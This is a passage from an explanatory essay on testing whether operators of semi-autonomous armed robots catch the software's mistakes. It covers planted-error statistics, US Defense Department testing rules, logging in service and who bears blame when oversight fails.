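Station A has good software and an attentive operator, while Station B has worse software and an operator who approves almost everything. In service, nobody would have the information in the first row, because they would have to investigate every proposal to find out which were wrong. Only the last row shows the difference between the stations, because the testers know which errors they planted.

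A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because the operator may be catching bad proposals or rejecting good ones because she distrusts the robot. Testers therefore have to count overrides of wrong proposals and overrides of right ones separately. An operator who overrides 95 per cent of wrong proposals and 2 per cent of right ones is checking well, whereas one who overrides 95 per cent of each is hardly using the software.

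### How many planted errors are enough

If operators miss a fraction *m* of errors like those in the test, and each error is an independent trial, the chance that they catch *n* in a row is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

Operators who miss 5 per cent of errors have a 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046 chance of catching all 60. A perfect run of 60 is therefore good evidence that the true miss rate is below 5 per cent, but not that it is near zero. Similar evidence for a rate below 1 per cent requires a perfect run of about 300 errors, since 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049. Dividing 3 by the number of errors in a perfect run gives the approximate upper limit on the miss rate.

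Even if the true miss rate is 1 per cent, operators will miss at least one of 60 planted errors 45 per cent of the time, so a test that allows no misses would fail nearly half of such stations. Testers can allow a few misses if they plant more errors. The table gives the numbers for 95 per cent confidence.

| Misses allowed | Errors needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Errors needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
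|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 299 errors, see one miss and then extend the test to 473, they get a second chance to pass, which lowers the confidence below 95 per cent.

At five errors a shift, 300 errors take 60 shifts, or 360 hours. Spreading those shifts across many soldiers makes the test more reliable, because errors put to the same person are not independent. Suppose that one soldier in 20 misses half of all planted errors and the others miss none, for an average miss rate of 2.5 per cent. If ten soldiers face 30 errors each, there is a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of them is a poor monitor. All 300 errors would then be caught, which would appear to prove a miss rate below 1 per cent. With 60 soldiers working one shift each, the chance of having no poor monitor falls to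 about 5 per cent, though a perfect record is slightly more likely than that because a poor monitor could catch all five errors by luck. The planted errors also have to include each kind of failure being tested, since a soldier who notices mislabelled spades may still miss frozen video.

For rare but grave errors, even 300 planted errors are too few. Suppose an army has 100 such stations, and the software at each makes one mistaken request to fire a month, or 1,200 a year across all stations. If operators missed 1 per cent of them, there would be 12 mistaken shootings a year. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent, or about one mistaken shooting a year, testers would have to plant some 3,000 errors over 600 shifts without operators missing any. Few programmes will pay for that, and they would have to repeat the test after any major change to the station.

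Reducing the number of mistaken requests is easier than reducing the operator's miss rate. Cutting mistaken requests from 1,200 to 120 saves as many people as cutting the miss rate tenfold, and testers can measure the software's errors on thousands of recorded scenes without an operator. But they can't just multiply the software's error rate by the operator's miss rate, because the two are probably related. If a blurred thermal image leads the software to classify a spade as a rifle, the operator will probably make the same mistake. The planted errors should therefore include real mistakes by the software, which may be harder to catch than ones testers invent.

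Testers should also investigate every miss, even if the station passes. If one operator approves a shot because she thinks "area clear" means there are no civilians present, when it means only that there are no friendly soldiers, the designer should change the wording.

### What American rules require

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the military buys them. The tests must look for unanticipated behaviour and consider enemies who adapt. The military services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate human judgment.

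Autonomous weapons that need senior approval go through two reviews. Before formal development, officials check that the design would allow human judgment, which a drawing of the interface could show, and that test plans exist. Before fielding, they have to verify that the interface, training and tactics "have been demonstrated" to allow it, which requires evidence from people using the real interface.

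The four robots on the road would be exempt from that second check because they count as semi-autonomous, although officials have to document the exemption. Robot 4 would still need testing, and its interface would have to meet the directive's general requirements, but no senior official would have to confirm that somebody had demonstrated human judgment at its station. The exemption is based on the assumption that an operator who selects the target is exercising judgment, and a planted-error test is meant to check that assumption. The waiver for urgent cases covers the senior reviews and does not mention the separate testing duties.

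The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing (testing under realistic conditions), gives more detailed instructions for testing the operator. Testers must evaluate whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it is outside the conditions it was built for, and the user's "ability to recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors". Planting errors is an obvious way to test this, though the manual doesn't prescribe it or set a pass mark. The manual does require testers to keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, and it would make sense to keep a list of planted errors secret too.

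The manual leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so if a language model writes the explanations shown beside a request to fire, the designer will have to test that part of the station another way.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises on earlier tests, while a system is still in development. It recommends measures that account for stress, workload and fatigue, and clear, testable rules for handing control between person and machine. For systems with a human in the loop, testers should focus on whether the interface supports informed decisions. For systems with a human on the loop, testers should check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts people, and whether people respond well.

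That division oversimplifies the road example. The operator is in the loop for firing, but she can approve one robot's request without noticing that another robot has gone wrong. A test of how she responds to alerts will also miss any failure that doesn't trigger one, such as the camera following the dog.

The guidebook describes the department's models and measures for people working with autonomous systems as "not yet comprehensive or mature", and warns that reaction time and accuracy may not capture how people perform in a complex, changing setting. The Department of Defense's companion guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), nonetheless calls testing of calibrated trust and human-machine teaming critical. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue that testing has focused on how well the machine works and neglected how it fits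 with its operators.

### What the public can see

Published results are much scarcer than published guidance. None of these official documents reports how often the operators of an armed robot noticed its mistakes. Such results may exist in classified files or company reports. The closest recent evidence is the 2025 experiment with West Point cadets, who judged pictures of aircraft but did not control robots.

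The senior reviews are hardly more visible. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive to specific weapons. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knows that operators miss frozen video will try to freeze it. But the department could publish the number of operators, the number of planted errors and the share they caught without revealing which errors they missed. Without such figures, outsiders cannot check whether operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

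The rules may also loosen. In a June 2026 letter about the update the White House had ordered, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgment.

*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) makes a sound case for speed. A model in the field benefits from retraining on current data from the war, but testing can take longer than the supplier needs to build the next version. The paper proposes that the military place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, to give advice when a company wants it. Reviewers would then work alongside the developers instead of waiting until the end.

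Early advice would also help with the operator's station, since an adviser could object to a confusing screen while it was still cheap to change. But advisers who have spent a year helping to design a screen can't judge it well, for much the same reason that the developers can't. Their advice can shorten the final test by removing obvious faults, but people who didn't help to build the station should still plant the errors and count how many the operators miss.

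### Checking the station in service

A station that passes testing can still get worse as the software and road traffic change and operators develop habits. The directive requires monitoring for changes in the environment, the data and the way people use an autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense manual calls for the ability to return to an earlier version if problems appear.

The most important record is of what the operator saw. A copy of Robot 4's video is not enough, because it may be sharp and complete when the version on her screen was blurred, 3 seconds old, and half hidden behind an alert. The log should store the picture she received, the label and its wording, the other alerts on the screen, what she opened, and when she pressed each button. Six hours of four compressed video streams, at 3 megabits a second each, takes about 32 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.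 The robots and the station also need synchronised clocks. If they differ by 2 seconds, an investigator may conclude that she fired after a child appeared when she actually fired before.

These logs can show whether approval times are drifting. If the typical time to approve a route falls from 20 seconds to 8 over three months, operators may have become more skilled, or they may have stopped checking. An operator who approves a request within 4 seconds cannot have watched all of a ten-second replay at normal speed. Where the times alone don't show whether operators are checking, the army needs to plant errors again. If operators approve faster and still catch as many errors, they have probably improved. Commanders should not set a target for approval times, because operators would learn to wait before pressing the button.

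Airport screening software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage, then notifies the screener that the threat was false. An army could similarly plant faulty route changes during quiet shifts. It should not plant fake requests to fire while the guns are loaded, because an operator who gets used to them may mistake a real request for a test and approve it carelessly. Those tests should be run in a simulator, or on the real station with the guns physically disconnected.

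New software needs its own test, even if it is more accurate, because operators learn which mistakes a robot tends to make. If the old version confused spades with rifles at dusk, experienced operators will look hard at long objects at dusk. They will be unprepared for a new version that gets those right but mistakes irrigation pipes for rifles at noon. Wood and Hamilton warn that even small changes to the training data can significantly alter a model's behaviour.

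The directive requires testing after changes, and may require a new test of the whole system if the robot can move between its operating states in a new way, such as from "watch" to "ready to fire" without a command. Retraining the recognition software might not change those states, so testers could confirm that the safety features still work without ever testing the new version with an operator.

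A full test with 300 planted errors is impractical for every monthly update, but a quicker check can show when one is necessary. Testers can run last month's recorded scenes through the old and new versions and look at every label that differs. If the new version makes fewer mistakes of the same kinds, a short test with a few operators may be enough. If it makes new kinds of mistakes, the army should plant those in particular and tell the operators about them before using the new version on the road.

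### Who answers when oversight fails

If Robot 4 kills a farmer after the operator approves the shot, the log will contain the operator's name and the time she pressed the button, but not the name of the person who decided to leave the wide view out of the interface.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", argues that blame tends to settle on operators even if they had only limited control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the people behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open but a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed. The light showed only the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. Early accounts nevertheless put much of the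 blame on the operators.

The same pattern appeared again in 2018, when a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators criticised the company's safety practices as well as the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The usual reply is that military responsibility doesn't stop at the operator. The directive requires appropriate care from those who authorise or direct the use of these weapons, as well as from those who operate them. The White House memorandum of June 2026 likewise holds commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting its obligations at every level of command. Under international law, commanders can be criminally responsible for war crimes that they should have known about and failed to prevent. After the Uruzgan strike, investigators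 blamed the command posts as well as the Predator crew. The American investigation of the Tornado shootdown cleared the Patriot crew of negligence, so operators don't always take the blame.

The reply is right about commanders' duties but weaker about designers. The directive makes officials responsible for the interface but sets no penalty for a bad one. American courts also protect military contractors. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot sued over an escape hatch that opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut after a crash at sea. The Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. By the same reasoning, the maker of a confusing screen could escape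 liability because an official had approved it.

Test records can help assign blame more fairly. If testers reported that operators missed one in five mislabelled spades and an official fielded the station anyway, that official should answer for the decision, and the maker should answer for any faults it hid. If nobody ran such a test, the people who skipped it should have to explain why. The operator can still be at fault, even if the interface was confusing, when the log shows that she had 40 seconds to spare but approved the shot after 2 seconds without looking at a clear picture or reading a report of a child.

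Armies will have to preserve records of design decisions, waivers and test results as carefully as they preserve the log of the operator's button presses. The log can show an investigator what the operator did in the final 45 seconds, but not how other people decided, over several years, what the interface would show her.
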